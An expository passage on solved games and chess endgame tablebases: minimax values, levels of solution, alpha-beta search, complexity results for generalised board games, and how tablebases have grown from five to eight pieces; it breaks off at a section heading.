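# Solved Games and Chess Endgame Tablebases: How Fast Does Computation Close the Gap to Optimal Play?

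## Optimal play, solved games and how distance from perfection is measured

A solved game is one with a proven result under perfect play. Connect Four is a win for the player who moves first, and checkers is a draw. Chess and Go remain unsolved, although programs have outplayed the best humans at both for years. Solved games are rare examples of difficult tasks with a known ceiling, so anyone can measure how far a human's or machine's moves fall short of the best possible ones. This makes them useful for studying whether agents with limited computation become nearly perfect as computation gets cheaper, or whether a gap remains that more hardware hardly narrows.

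*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats humans or strong practical opponents, from perfect play, which picks an optimal move in every legal position. A program can be superhuman without being perfect. Measuring how far it falls short requires an exact definition of "optimal" and a measure of distance from it.

### Game trees and the minimax value

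The simplest case is a game between two players who move in turn, see the whole position, roll no dice and have opposite interests. Put the starting position at the top of a page, draw a line down to each position that a legal move can produce, and repeat until every line ends in a finished game. The drawing is the game tree. Each end point carries a score, say +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and those scores determine what every earlier position is worth. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, writes the rule from the viewpoint of the player to move:

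$$V(p) = \begin{cases} \text{the final score}, & \text{if the game is over at } p,\\ \max_{m}\, -V(p \cdot m), & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p \cdot m$ is the position that move $m$ produces. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the mover. $V(p)$ is the minimax value, or game-theoretic value: the result when neither side makes a mistake.

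A small game of Nim illustrates the rule. It starts with two heaps, one of one stone and one of two. The players take turns removing one or more stones from a single heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The game has only five positions if the order of the heaps is ignored.

| Stones in the heaps | Positions the mover can reach | Value for the mover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | none (the opponent took the last stone) | −1 |
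| 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | +1 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 1; 0 and 0 | +1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 and 2; 1 and 1; 0 and 1 | +1 |

The first player has three legal moves. Taking the lone stone leaves a heap of two, which the opponent clears. Taking the whole heap of two leaves one stone, which the opponent also takes. Removing one stone from the larger heap leaves two heaps of one, so the opponent must take one stone and the first player takes the last. The starting position is therefore a win for the first player, but only the third move preserves it. The position "0 and 1" appears on three branches of the tree but needs only one row in the table. Retrograde analysis, the method used to build chess endgame tables, fills in such a table by working backward from the finished positions.

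A move can keep the value of a position or lower it, but never raise it, because the value already assumes the best move. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) accordingly define a mistake as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Every other move counts as correct, even one that makes a win slower than necessary.

### Why perfect players can differ

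In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves keep the draw, so a perfect player may begin anywhere. Games with chance can also allow more than one optimal choice. In *Strongly Solving 2048₄ₓ₃*, Kaneko and Yamashita (2025) solved a reduced version of 2048, a one-player puzzle of sliding numbered tiles. New tiles appear at random, so the value of a position is an expected score. They note that there can be several optimal ways to play, but all of them give each position the same value.

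A player who always keeps a won position won may still shuffle back and forth forever without winning, so solvers usually also store the number of moves to the win, as *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) explains. The paper also covers "ultra-strong" solutions, which choose among equally correct moves the ones most likely to lead a fallible opponent into a mistake. Two perfect players may therefore differ greatly in how many games they win against ordinary opponents.

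Whether a move is a mistake also depends on the scoring. In Othello, a move that gives up ten discs but still wins is an error only if the margin of victory counts. In Takizawa's terms, playing to win and playing for margin are two different games with the same rules of movement. The Connect Four solver that Kong and colleagues use to evaluate moves scores quick wins higher than slow ones, so matching its top-scoring moves is a stricter test than keeping the win.

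### Three levels of solution

Researchers distinguish three levels of solving a game, and *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) still uses the traditional definitions.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when only the value of its starting position is known. Hex is the standard example. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombic board, each trying to connect one pair of opposite sides. A full board always has exactly one winner, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that same strategy, because an extra stone never does harm in Hex. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible, so the winning strategy must be the first player's. This argument holds on a board of any size, but it does not identify the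 winning moves.

A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the game's value from the starting position against any defence. Checkers is solved in this sense. A strong solution gives the value of every legal position, including those reached only through mistakes. The definitions tacitly require the computation to be feasible. Otherwise, a short program that searches the entire game tree would count as a solution of chess, even though it would take far too long to make its first move.

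A weak solution guarantees a player the value of the starting position but, unlike a strong solution, doesn't necessarily contain the move that punishes an opponent's blunder. Takizawa therefore proposes an intermediate level, "semi-strongly solved", which selects one optimal move in each position and covers every position that can arise when one player always makes the selected move and the other plays anything. In Connect Four, this set of positions is about nine thousand times smaller than the set a published strong solution covers. It excludes positions that can arise only if both players err and those that can arise only through optimal moves other than the selected ones.

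A game can also be strongly solved in part. An endgame tablebase contains the value of every chess position with up to a certain number of pieces, currently seven. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases with ordinary chess programs, which find strong moves in any position but usually don't guarantee their quality.

### How programs choose moves

Outside such tables, a program has to estimate. The classical method looks some plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), applies an evaluation function to the positions at the edge of the search, and passes those estimates back up by the minimax rule as though they were true values. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that provably cannot affect the choice. For a long time, Stockfish, a leading free chess program, evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure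 and king safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which instead uses a neural network that takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then runs simulated continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely visited, and AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training, AlphaZero uses the same search to play against itself, and after each game the training algorithm adjusts the network to predict the result and imitate the search's choices. This imitation improves the network because the network plays better with search than without it. AlphaZero won a match against Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70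 million. Since 2020, Stockfish has also used a neural network in its evaluation.

The raw policy is the network's choice of move without search. The search budget is the number of positions a program may examine, or simulations it may run, before it moves.

### Measures of distance

The strictest standard is a proof that a strategy achieves the value of the game. A program that errs once in a billion positions fails this standard, just as a beginner does.

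Where a solution exists, one can instead count a program's mistakes against it. The resulting error rate depends on which positions are counted. Haque and colleagues leave out positions in which every move has the same outcome, because no move there can be a mistake and including them would lower any program's error rate. The rate also depends on how the positions arise. A small AlphaZero-style program that Kong and colleagues trained on Connect Four agreed with the solver on 79% of moves in games against itself, but on only 59% in positions that began from random moves. An average error rate also doesn't show whether an opponent can reach the positions where the program makes mistakes.

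For unsolved games the usual measure is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, give the formula for the expected score of player $i$ against player $j$, with a draw counting as half a point:

$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

With a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and the expected score $E$ is $1/(1 + 0.316)$, or about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. After each game, a player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score and $K$ sets the size of the adjustment.

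The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 2400 has the same expected score against one rated 2200 as an 1800 has against a 1600, and adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. Elo therefore has no fixed point for perfect play, and it can miss progress that everyone shares. Ben-Moshe and Genesove examined 3.9 million tournament games and found that the share of draws rose from about 24% to 28% after much stronger free chess programs appeared in 2020, while the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. Draws are more common among stronger players, so they read this as a broad improvement that did not show up in the ratings. They could not observe the moves or who had studied with a program, so the cause of the shift is less certain than the shift itself.

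Elo has other weaknesses near the top. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and consult programs, about 95% of games between the highest-rated players end in draws. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, designed a new rating system for the correspondence chess federation because its ratings had stagnated. A single number also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists this among several defects of Elo. Finally, perfect players differ in how well they exploit errors, so perfect play has no single Elo rating in a game that is a draw.

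Ratings can measure distance from perfection when a perfect player is available as a reference. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex on boards up to 9×9, where the program MoHex plays perfectly. He set MoHex's rating to zero, so a rating of −50 meant 50 points short of perfection. Nobody can do this for chess or Go, because no available program plays either game perfectly.

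A handicap measures the difference in strength between players in the game's own units. In Go, the weaker player may place several extra stones before play begins, and the difference is the number of stones that makes the contest even. The scale could ideally show how many stones a perfect player could give the best program, but every actual handicap match compares two fallible players.

Exploitability is how much a strategy loses on average to the opponent that counters it best. It is the natural measure for games with hidden information, such as poker, where good play requires randomness. For example, a player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each in rock-paper-scissors played for one point. The best counter is playing paper every time, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25 points per game. Choosing each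 option a third of the time reduces it to zero. When both players' strategies have zero exploitability, they form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, extend the older terms for solved games to games with hidden information and call two-player limit hold'em "essentially weakly solved".

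Exploitability has the advantage of not depending on which opponents are available. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward a brittle program that takes advantage of their particular flaws but is itself easy to beat. But exploitability is a severe measure, because a deterministic program that errs in a single reachable position can lose every game to an opponent who knows how to reach that position, even if the program rarely errs and has a high rating.

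### Three uses of computation

"Cheaper computation" can refer to several things, including training a program and choosing its moves. To train for chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, while 64 newer ones adjusted the network. In its match with Stockfish, the trained program ran on one machine with four such processors and took a minute per move. Jones found that in Hex, training and search can substitute for each other to a considerable extent, so a better-trained network needs less search to play equally well.

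Proving is the third. A player needs only the right move in the current position, whereas a prover must also deal with every reply the opponent might try. Kaneko and Yamashita's solution of the small 2048 board covers more than 1.15 trillion positions. They computed it in a few days on a personal computer, and a table sufficient for optimal play fits in under 300 gibibytes. With such a table, perfect play takes one lookup per move. The computation needed to solve a game is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed to play it perfectly, and possibly a very loose one. A trained program may find the same moves with far less computation, but nobody can be sure that it does without a solution to compare it with.

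## Theory: how the computation for perfect play grows with the size of a game

### Why every position has a value

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the first formal theorem about games in a 1913 article on chess. Its modern form is that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) extends this to every two-player game with alternating moves and complete information that ends after a finite number of stages.

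Applying the minimax rule backward from the final positions to the start proves the value of a game that must end.

Chess without a stopping rule needs more care, because a game can go on forever. In 1928–29 the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár described the winning positions in a way that covers this case. White's collection starts with the positions in which White has given checkmate. It grows by adding every position where White can move into the collection and every position where Black must move into it. When no further position qualifies, the collection holds all of White's wins. The same procedure gives Black's collection. In any remaining position, the player to move can stay out of the opponent's collection, so neither side can force a win and the position is a draw.

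Zermelo himself cared more about how long a forced win can take. He claimed that it never needs more moves than the game has positions, because in a longer win some position would occur twice, and White could have played his later winning move the first time. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) recounts that Dénes König found a gap in this proof, since Black might also play differently the first time, and that Kalmár closed it. The paper also corrects two common errors about Zermelo's article. Zermelo did not reason backward from the end of the game, and he did not prove that White cannot lose, but left the value of the starting position open. He remarked that chess would lose its character as a game if that value were known exactly.

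### The price of looking ahead

The backward argument is also a way to compute perfect play, but it requires a lot of computation. If every position offers $b$ moves, then $b^d$ positions lie $d$ plies ahead. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, puts $b$ at about 35 for chess, which gives 1.5 million positions four plies ahead and more than two trillion eight plies ahead.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. Marsland illustrates it with a tree of three plies and two moves per position. The scores below are from the point of view of the first player, who also makes the last choice.

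| First player's move | Opponent's reply | Scores the first player can then choose from |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | 5 or 4 |
| A | a2 | 6 or 1 |
| B | b1 | 9 or 7 |
| B | b2 | 3 or 2 |

Reply a1 limits the first player to 5. Reply a2 allows at least 6, so the opponent will not choose it, and the search can skip the 1. Move A is therefore worth 5. Reply b1 allows 9 and b2 only 3, so B is worth 3, and the search chooses A after examining seven of the eight scores. If it had tried b2 before b1, it could have skipped b1 and examined only five scores, because b2 already limits B to at most 3.

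Five is the minimum here. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that even with perfect ordering of the moves, the search must examine

$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor} - 1$$

final positions, where the brackets round $d/2$ up and down. The exponent is halved for a simple reason. To prove that the first player can get at least 5, one good move is enough at each of that player's turns, but the proof must cover all the opponent's replies. To prove that the first player can get no more than 5, the roles are reversed. Each proof branches only at every other ply, and the two share one final position.

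| Plies | Final positions, plain search ($b = 35$) | Final positions, alpha-beta at best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion |

At best, then, each extra ply multiplies the work by an average of $\sqrt{35}$, or about 5.9. The increase is uneven, since going from eight plies to nine takes 18 times as much work, and going from nine to ten only about twice as much. Since 5.9⁴ is roughly 1,200, a thousand times more computation adds a little under four plies. With the worst ordering, alpha-beta prunes nothing, and the same increase adds a little under two.

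Real programs order their moves well. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello, on 20 test positions each. When one good move was enough to end the search of a position, the programs tried such a move first more than 90% of the time, except near the edge of the search. Overall, their search trees were within a small factor of the minimum size for this type of search. Choosing differently among sufficient moves can make the tree smaller still, but better ordering could no longer change the exponent.

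A program can also save work by recognising a position it has already reached by a different order of moves. This cut the minimal tree by a factor of four in chess at nine plies, and by a factor of nine in checkers at fifteen. The saving matters more as the search deepens. At 35 moves per position, a perfect alpha-beta search of an 80-ply chess game would end in about 10⁶² positions, but chess has only somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ distinct positions. A table of every position would therefore be smaller than the best possible tree, though still far too large for any existing computer.

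### Boards of arbitrary size

These figures apply to particular methods, and a better algorithm might avoid both the tree and the table. Complexity theory can sometimes rule that out, but only for problems whose size can grow without limit, so theorists generalise chess, checkers and Go to boards of $n \times n$ squares. The problem is to decide, for an arbitrary position, whether the player to move can force a win.

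EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in time $2^{p(s)}$, where $s$ is the length of the input and $p$ is a polynomial. Generalised chess is in EXPTIME because retrograde analysis can evaluate every position, and the number of positions is at most exponential in the number of squares, since each square is empty or holds one of a fixed number of pieces. A problem in EXPTIME is EXPTIME-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some problems in EXPTIME provably need exponential time, so no EXPTIME-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, count this among the few true lower bounds in complexity theory. It doesn't depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

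At first, theorists could prove such bounds only for games they had invented for the purpose. According to the survey in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), results for familiar games came in 1981 for chess, 1983 for Go and 1984 for checkers. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved the chess result in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n\*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N* (1981). Their version of chess keeps one king per side and adds pawns, bishops, rooks and queens as the board grows. J. M. Robson proved the results for Go under Japanese rules and for checkers with no limit on the length of play.

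If a chess or checkers game is drawn after a polynomial number of moves without progress, the problem drops to PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Othello and Hex are also PSPACE-complete, because each move fills a space on the board. Theorists believe that such problems need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. The unconditional lower bound therefore applies to chess with no limit on moves without progress, but not to the version that generalises the usual drawing rule.

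A ban on repeating any earlier position has the opposite effect. It forces every game to end, yet it makes generalised chess and checkers complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, because the players have to take account of the whole history of the game. Go under Chinese rules has such a ban, and its exact complexity has been open since 1984. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) proves that the game is EXPSPACE-complete if the input includes a compact circuit that recognises the positions already played, but the question remains open without that circuit.

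### What hardness results leave open

None of these theorems applies to the ordinary 8×8 board. It has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table solves it, and in complexity theory a task of fixed size takes constant time, however long that is. Researchers therefore did not contradict Robson's proof when they solved standard checkers 23 years later.

The theorems also concern the worst case. A hardness proof constructs unusual positions that encode another difficult problem, and most such proofs don't establish whether those positions could arise in a game. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein doubted that players could reach theirs from any reasonable start. Bläser and Czerner's positions can arise through legal moves, though those moves may not be sensible. Even when arbitrary positions are hard to judge, the starting position may not be. The winner from the start of Hex is known on every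 board size, although judging an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete.

Finally, the problem requires a correct answer every time. The theorems neither rule out nor guarantee a program that uses little computation and seldom errs. Whether one exists for a given game has to be determined by experiment.

### When structure replaces enumeration

Size alone does not make a game hard. Fraenkel (2006) points out that moderately large games of Nim have more possible moves than chess, yet have a very easy winning strategy. Charles Bouton found it in 1901. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and combines them by exclusive or (XOR), which puts a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 in the others. The player to move can force a win unless the result is zero.

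In Nim, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 stones are written in binary as 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. The winning move reduces the heap of 3 to 1, which changes only that column and leaves every column even. Any move by the opponent changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make every column even again by reducing a heap that has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. When no stones are left, every column is even, so it is the opponent who faces that position and loses. This method takes so little computation that a pocket calculator could play perfectly from any of the 10⁹⁰ positions possible with thirty heaps of up to 999 stones each.

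The rule extends beyond Nim to finite impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available and the player who cannot move loses. Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy showed in the 1930s that every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap, the Grundy number, is the smallest whole number that doesn't occur among the Grundy numbers of the positions one move away. When a position splits into independent parts, XOR combines their numbers, so a program can study each part separately instead of every combination. Fraenkel (1996), in *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess*, describes the main contribution of the classical theory as providing a polynomial strategy even though the full graph of positions is exponential. He adds that slight changes to the rules can make the analysis considerably harder.

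Theory often reduces the search without making it unnecessary. In Sprouts, players take turns joining spots on paper with curves, and the starting number of spots sets the game's size. In *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond*, Čížek, Balko and Schmid (2025) used Grundy numbers to shrink the game tree and spread the search over many processors. The search ran about 333 times as fast on 1,024 processor cores as on one. They solved 42 new starting positions, nearly doubling the number known, although the tree still grows exponentially. All the results fit a 1991 conjecture that the first player wins exactly when the number of spots leaves a remainder of 3, 4 or 5 when divided by six. A proof of the conjecture would determine the winner for every number of spots.

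Computers can sometimes find such regularities too. *A Finite Automaton Approach to Combinatorial Games* (Liang, 2026) presents an algorithm for certain games with heaps. The algorithm first constructs a candidate automaton, a simple machine that reads a position symbol by symbol and classifies it as won or lost. It then formally checks whether the classification obeys the rules of the game. If the check succeeds, evaluating any position takes time proportional to the length of its description.

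A learning program may not find the strategy for perfect play even when a short formula describes it. *Impartial Games* (2022) tested an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and found that it struggled more as the board grew. Parity is the likely cause, because changing one heap by one stone can reverse the result. Positions that look alike therefore give little guidance, and the outcomes of games between imperfect players are unreliable training examples. According to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, the method can work on small boards, but on larger ones the program's predictions approach random guessing. The computation needed for perfect play in Nim thus depends enormously on the method, and these experiments don't show what a program with a more suitable representation could learn.

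John Nash proved, by an argument known as strategy stealing, that the first player wins Hex with perfect play, but Demaine and Hearn report no efficient description of a winning strategy for general boards. In a close relative of Hex, two players compete to connect two points of a network. This problem is PSPACE-complete if the players claim the network's junctions, but a polynomial algorithm solves it if they claim the links between junctions instead.

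### Fixed games and growing games

In theory, a fixed game can be played perfectly with enough computation, and the amount needed is no more than it takes to tabulate every position. As the board grows, the computation needed for a table can increase faster than any steady improvement in hardware. Each point on a Go board is empty, black or white, so going from 9×9 to 10×10 adds 19 points and multiplies the possible arrangements by 3¹⁹, about 1.2 billion. Keeping up with that increase takes thirty doublings of computing power, and the step from 18×18 to 19×19 takes 59. A better algorithm may lower these numbers, but for the EXPTIME-complete games no algorithm can reduce the worst case to polynomial growth. These theorems don't determine how steeply the computation rises for play that is excellent but not perfect, so Jones's measurements of training compute on successive sizes of Hex board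 are useful.

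## Complete tables: chess endgames

The chessboard has a fixed size, but the number of pieces on it, including kings and pawns, can serve as a measure of the problem's size. King and rook against king, for example, is a three-piece ending. When few pieces remain, a computer can find the value of every possible position, and each additional piece makes the computation larger.

### Working backward from checkmate

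Retrograde analysis turns Kalmár's construction into a program. *Learning to Play* (2026) traces endgame databases back to early proposals by the mathematician Richard Bellman and by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories. The ending of king and rook against king illustrates the method well, and Thomas Ströhlein included it in a 1970 doctoral thesis.

The program first lists every legal placement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing in an ending without pawns, so the program has to consider only ten of the 64 squares for the black king. For each of those, the white king has at most 60 possible squares and the rook has 62, which gives fewer than 37,200 placements.

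Next, the program marks the checkmates, in which Black is in check and has no legal move. From each checkmate, it takes back one White move in every possible way. White can give mate from any of the resulting positions, so the program marks them as won in one ply.

Taking back a Black move requires more care, because Black may have had a better one. The program therefore checks all of Black's other moves from the earlier position and marks that position as lost for Black only if each of them also leads to a position already marked as a win for White.

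The program repeats these two steps, moving one ply further from mate each time. The table shows one line of play, with each square named by a letter for its column and a number for its row.

| Plies to mate | Side to move | White king | Rook | Black king | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | b6 | h8 | b8 | Checkmate |
| 1 | White | b6 | h1 | b8 | The rook can give mate on h8 |
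| 2 | Black | b6 | h1 | a8 | Black's only legal move is to b8 |
| 3 | White | c6 | h1 | a8 | The white king can go to b6 |

The process stops when a round adds no new marks. In this ending the longest wins take 16 moves. Every position still unmarked is a draw, for example because Black is in stalemate or can take an unprotected rook.

Captures and promotions lead to another table. In king and rook against king, if Black takes the rook, only the kings remain and the game is a draw. Larger endings need the finished tables of all the endings they can turn into, so programmers work from fewest pieces to most, and for each number of pieces they begin with the endings that have no pawns. *Op1*, an article by the free chess server Lichess, reports that the table for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece endings. If pawns could promote only to queens,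 it would depend on just eight other endings, but some positions would have the wrong value, because occasionally only promotion to a lesser piece works.

### Distance to mate and the fifty-move rule

The rounds of marking also give each won or lost position a distance to mate, which is the number of moves to checkmate when the winning side mates as fast as possible and the losing side holds out as long as possible. A winning player who reduces this distance with every move is certain to reach checkmate.

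Knowing the distance to mate is still not enough under tournament rules, because either player may claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The fastest route to mate can exceed this limit even when a slower route would reset the count in time. Some tables therefore store the distance to zeroing, the number of moves until a winning capture or pawn move resets the count, or until mate if that comes first. A third measure, distance to conversion, is the number of moves to mate, a winning capture or a promotion.

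The fifty-move rule also changes the value of some positions, so a table that ignores it solves a slightly different game from one that respects it. Players call a position a "cursed win" when one side can force mate but the opponent can claim a draw first. In 1988 the international chess federation FIDE allowed 75 moves in several endings because tables had revealed wins that needed more than fifty. It withdrew the exceptions in 1992.

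### From five pieces to seven

Thompson and others extended the tables to all five-piece endings, and Eugene Nalimov completed the six-piece set in 2005. In 2012, a team at Moscow State University computed seven-piece tables on the Lomonosov supercomputer, leaving out endings with six pieces against a lone king. The Nalimov and Lomonosov tables store the distance to mate. Ronald de Man's newer Syzygy format stores the result and the distance to zeroing.

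| Pieces | Legal positions | Growth from one piece fewer | Size with distance to mate | Size in Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 207-fold | 7 GB | 1 GB (2013) |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 146-fold | 1.2 TB (2005) | 160 GB (2013) |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 112-fold | 140 TB (2012) | 18.4 TB (2018) |
| 8 | 38,200 trillion | 90-fold | none | 1,500–2,000 TB (estimate) |

revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* describes how Bojun Guo generated the seven-piece Syzygy set with de Man's program. It took five months on two machines, one of which had more than a terabyte of memory and could run 384 threads at once. Halfway through, de Man rewrote part of the program and made it much faster for endings without pawns. The finished set uses about 0.35 bits per position. Six years earlier, generating seven-piece tables had taken a supercomputer. Two large servers were now enough,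 partly because hardware had become cheaper, but the change of format alone also reduced storage by a factor of about 7.5 for both six and seven pieces.

### Eight pieces

Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist, circulated his first results on eight-piece endings in April 2021, according to Chess for All Ages' *Eight-piece Tablebase in the Lab* (2022). This was about fifteen years after he and Yakov Konoval published the first seven-piece results, and about thirty years after Lewis Stiller's early work on six pieces. In April 2021 Bourzutschky had generated about 15% of the eight-piece endings without pawns, and by May 2022 ChessBase (2022) was reporting his results for all of them. The tables were too large for him to share.

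In 2025 Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put part of the eight-piece set online at Lichess. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can promote unless a capture occurs. This restriction removes most of the work, because only 120 of the 2,256 ways to place two pawns on the board form such a pair. No move without a capture can break up the pair, so every such move stays within the partial set, and every capture leads to a seven-piece position whose value is already known. The programmers could therefore compute every value in the partial set correctly without computing the other eight-piece endings.

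The partial set has about 500 trillion positions, only 1.3% of all those with eight pieces. It covers about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice, because a game begins with eight pairs of opposing pawns and one pair often survives. The files take up 63 TiB (about 69 TB), nearly four times the size of the seven-piece Syzygy set, though they cover only slightly more positions. Their sizes differ so much because storage depends heavily on which distance a table records and how well it compresses.

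De Man released tb8gen, a generator for the complete set, in May 2026. Earlier plans had assumed tens of terabytes of memory, but tb8gen needs at most 128 GB because it keeps most of its intermediate data on disk. De Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated that all 2,520 tables would occupy 1.5 to 2 petabytes, with the largest files around 5 TB each. He did not expect anyone to complete the set before the end of 2030, "if ever".

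One of de Man's first tables, four knights against two rooks, took 5 hours and 40 minutes to generate on a desktop computer with 256 GB of memory. That ending is unusually small, because swapping two identical knights or rooks does not produce a new position. He estimated that the largest endings without pawns would take about fifty times as long, or 12.5 days each, and that an ending with one pawn might take a month. At that rate, the 792 endings with exactly one pawn would alone take one such machine 66 years.

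Many machines could share the work, since the 868 tables without pawns don't depend on one another. Later in the same discussion (Koistinen and syzygy, 2026), one participant estimated that finishing within a year would take about a hundred machines and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. De Man thought the real problem was finding someone to store and distribute two petabytes, which Urban Koistinen offered to do. No complete set exists yet, and Lichess describes one as "not on the horizon".

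The same discussion shows that tables are only as reliable as the programs that make them. For four knights against two rooks, de Man's statistics matched Bourzutschky's exactly. For five knights against a queen, with White to move, de Man found 459 fewer wins for White out of 99.7 billion, and he had no explanation. Either at least one table contains errors or the two programs treat some rare case differently. Even a discrepancy this small matters when a table is used as a proof, though it hardly matters to a player.

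### What another piece costs

Each extra piece has recently multiplied the number of positions by about a hundred, and the factor is falling. A rough count explains the decline. A new piece can be any of ten kinds (five types in two colours) and can stand on any of the $64-n$ empty squares. The order in which the pieces arrived doesn't matter, so the result must be divided by the new number of pieces other than kings:

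$$\frac{N_{n+1}}{N_n}\approx\frac{10\,(64-n)}{n-1}$$

Here $N_n$ is the number of positions with $n$ pieces. The formula gives 148, 116 and 95 for the last three steps, close to the actual 146, 112 and 90. For the step from 31 pieces to 32 it gives only 11.

Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, far fewer than the roughly 10⁶³ produced by multiplying by 90 for each of the remaining 24 pieces. The formula gives about 10⁵⁰, which is still too high because it allows impossible armies, such as thirty white queens. Storage is even harder to extrapolate because nobody knows how well tables for crowded boards would compress. But no plausible correction makes a 32-piece table feasible. With 10⁴⁰ positions at 0.35 bits each, it would be more than 10²³ times as large as the complete eight-piece set.

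The first results for six, seven and eight pieces came about fifteen years apart. A ninetyfold increase in fifteen years corresponds to one doubling every 2.3 years, so steady exponential improvement in computing has allowed one more piece about every fifteen years. These rough estimates apply only to tables of every position, not to a weak solution of chess or to a program that merely plays well.

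### Where the experts were wrong

People believed they understood endgames better than any other part of chess, and the tables made it possible to check. The most famous correction concerns two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz thought that the bishops usually won, but they published a position in which they believed the knight's side could hold. *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (EG, 1983), by the endgame specialist John Roycroft, reports that every authority since then had agreed with them.

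Roycroft had shown in 1972 that the bishops could force the knight out of its corner, but he could not tell whether the knight could set up the same defence in another corner. When Thompson asked him which five-piece ending to examine, he recommended this one. Using his chess computer Belle, Thompson found that the bishops win from the 1851 position and, apart from some quick draws, in the ending as a whole. The win can take 66 moves. Roycroft divided it into five phases. In the fourth, which lasts about 23 moves, the knight's side repeatedly seems about to break free, and Roycroft could not find these moves in any book.

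Players knew that a queen wins against a rook, but most thought the win fairly easy and did not know how hard a perfect defender could make it. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against Belle, which defended with a complete table. Browne failed to win within fifty moves, so the first game was a draw. Rubery recounts in *Mark Rubery Chess* that Browne then studied the ending and won the rematch by capturing the rook on move 50. DavidMMIX notes in *Browne v Belle* that the last 16 moves repeatedly reach positions in which Black would be safe if it were White's turn.

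The eight-piece tables have revealed similar gaps in games between leading players. In 1976, Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi agreed to a draw in a position that was a win for White. White could also have won a game between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky in 2000, although a familiar rule about the colour of the defender's bishop suggested a draw. One ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov is among the most analysed ever played. It took about thirty years to establish that Black had only one move that kept the draw, and the table confirms it.

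These cases show that agreement among experts, even for more than a century, did not prove a position's value. They don't show that human analysis was generally poor, because people write about the surprising corrections more than the confirmations. For example, the tables confirmed much of Alexey Troitsky's hand analysis of two knights against a pawn.

### Perfect moves that nobody can explain

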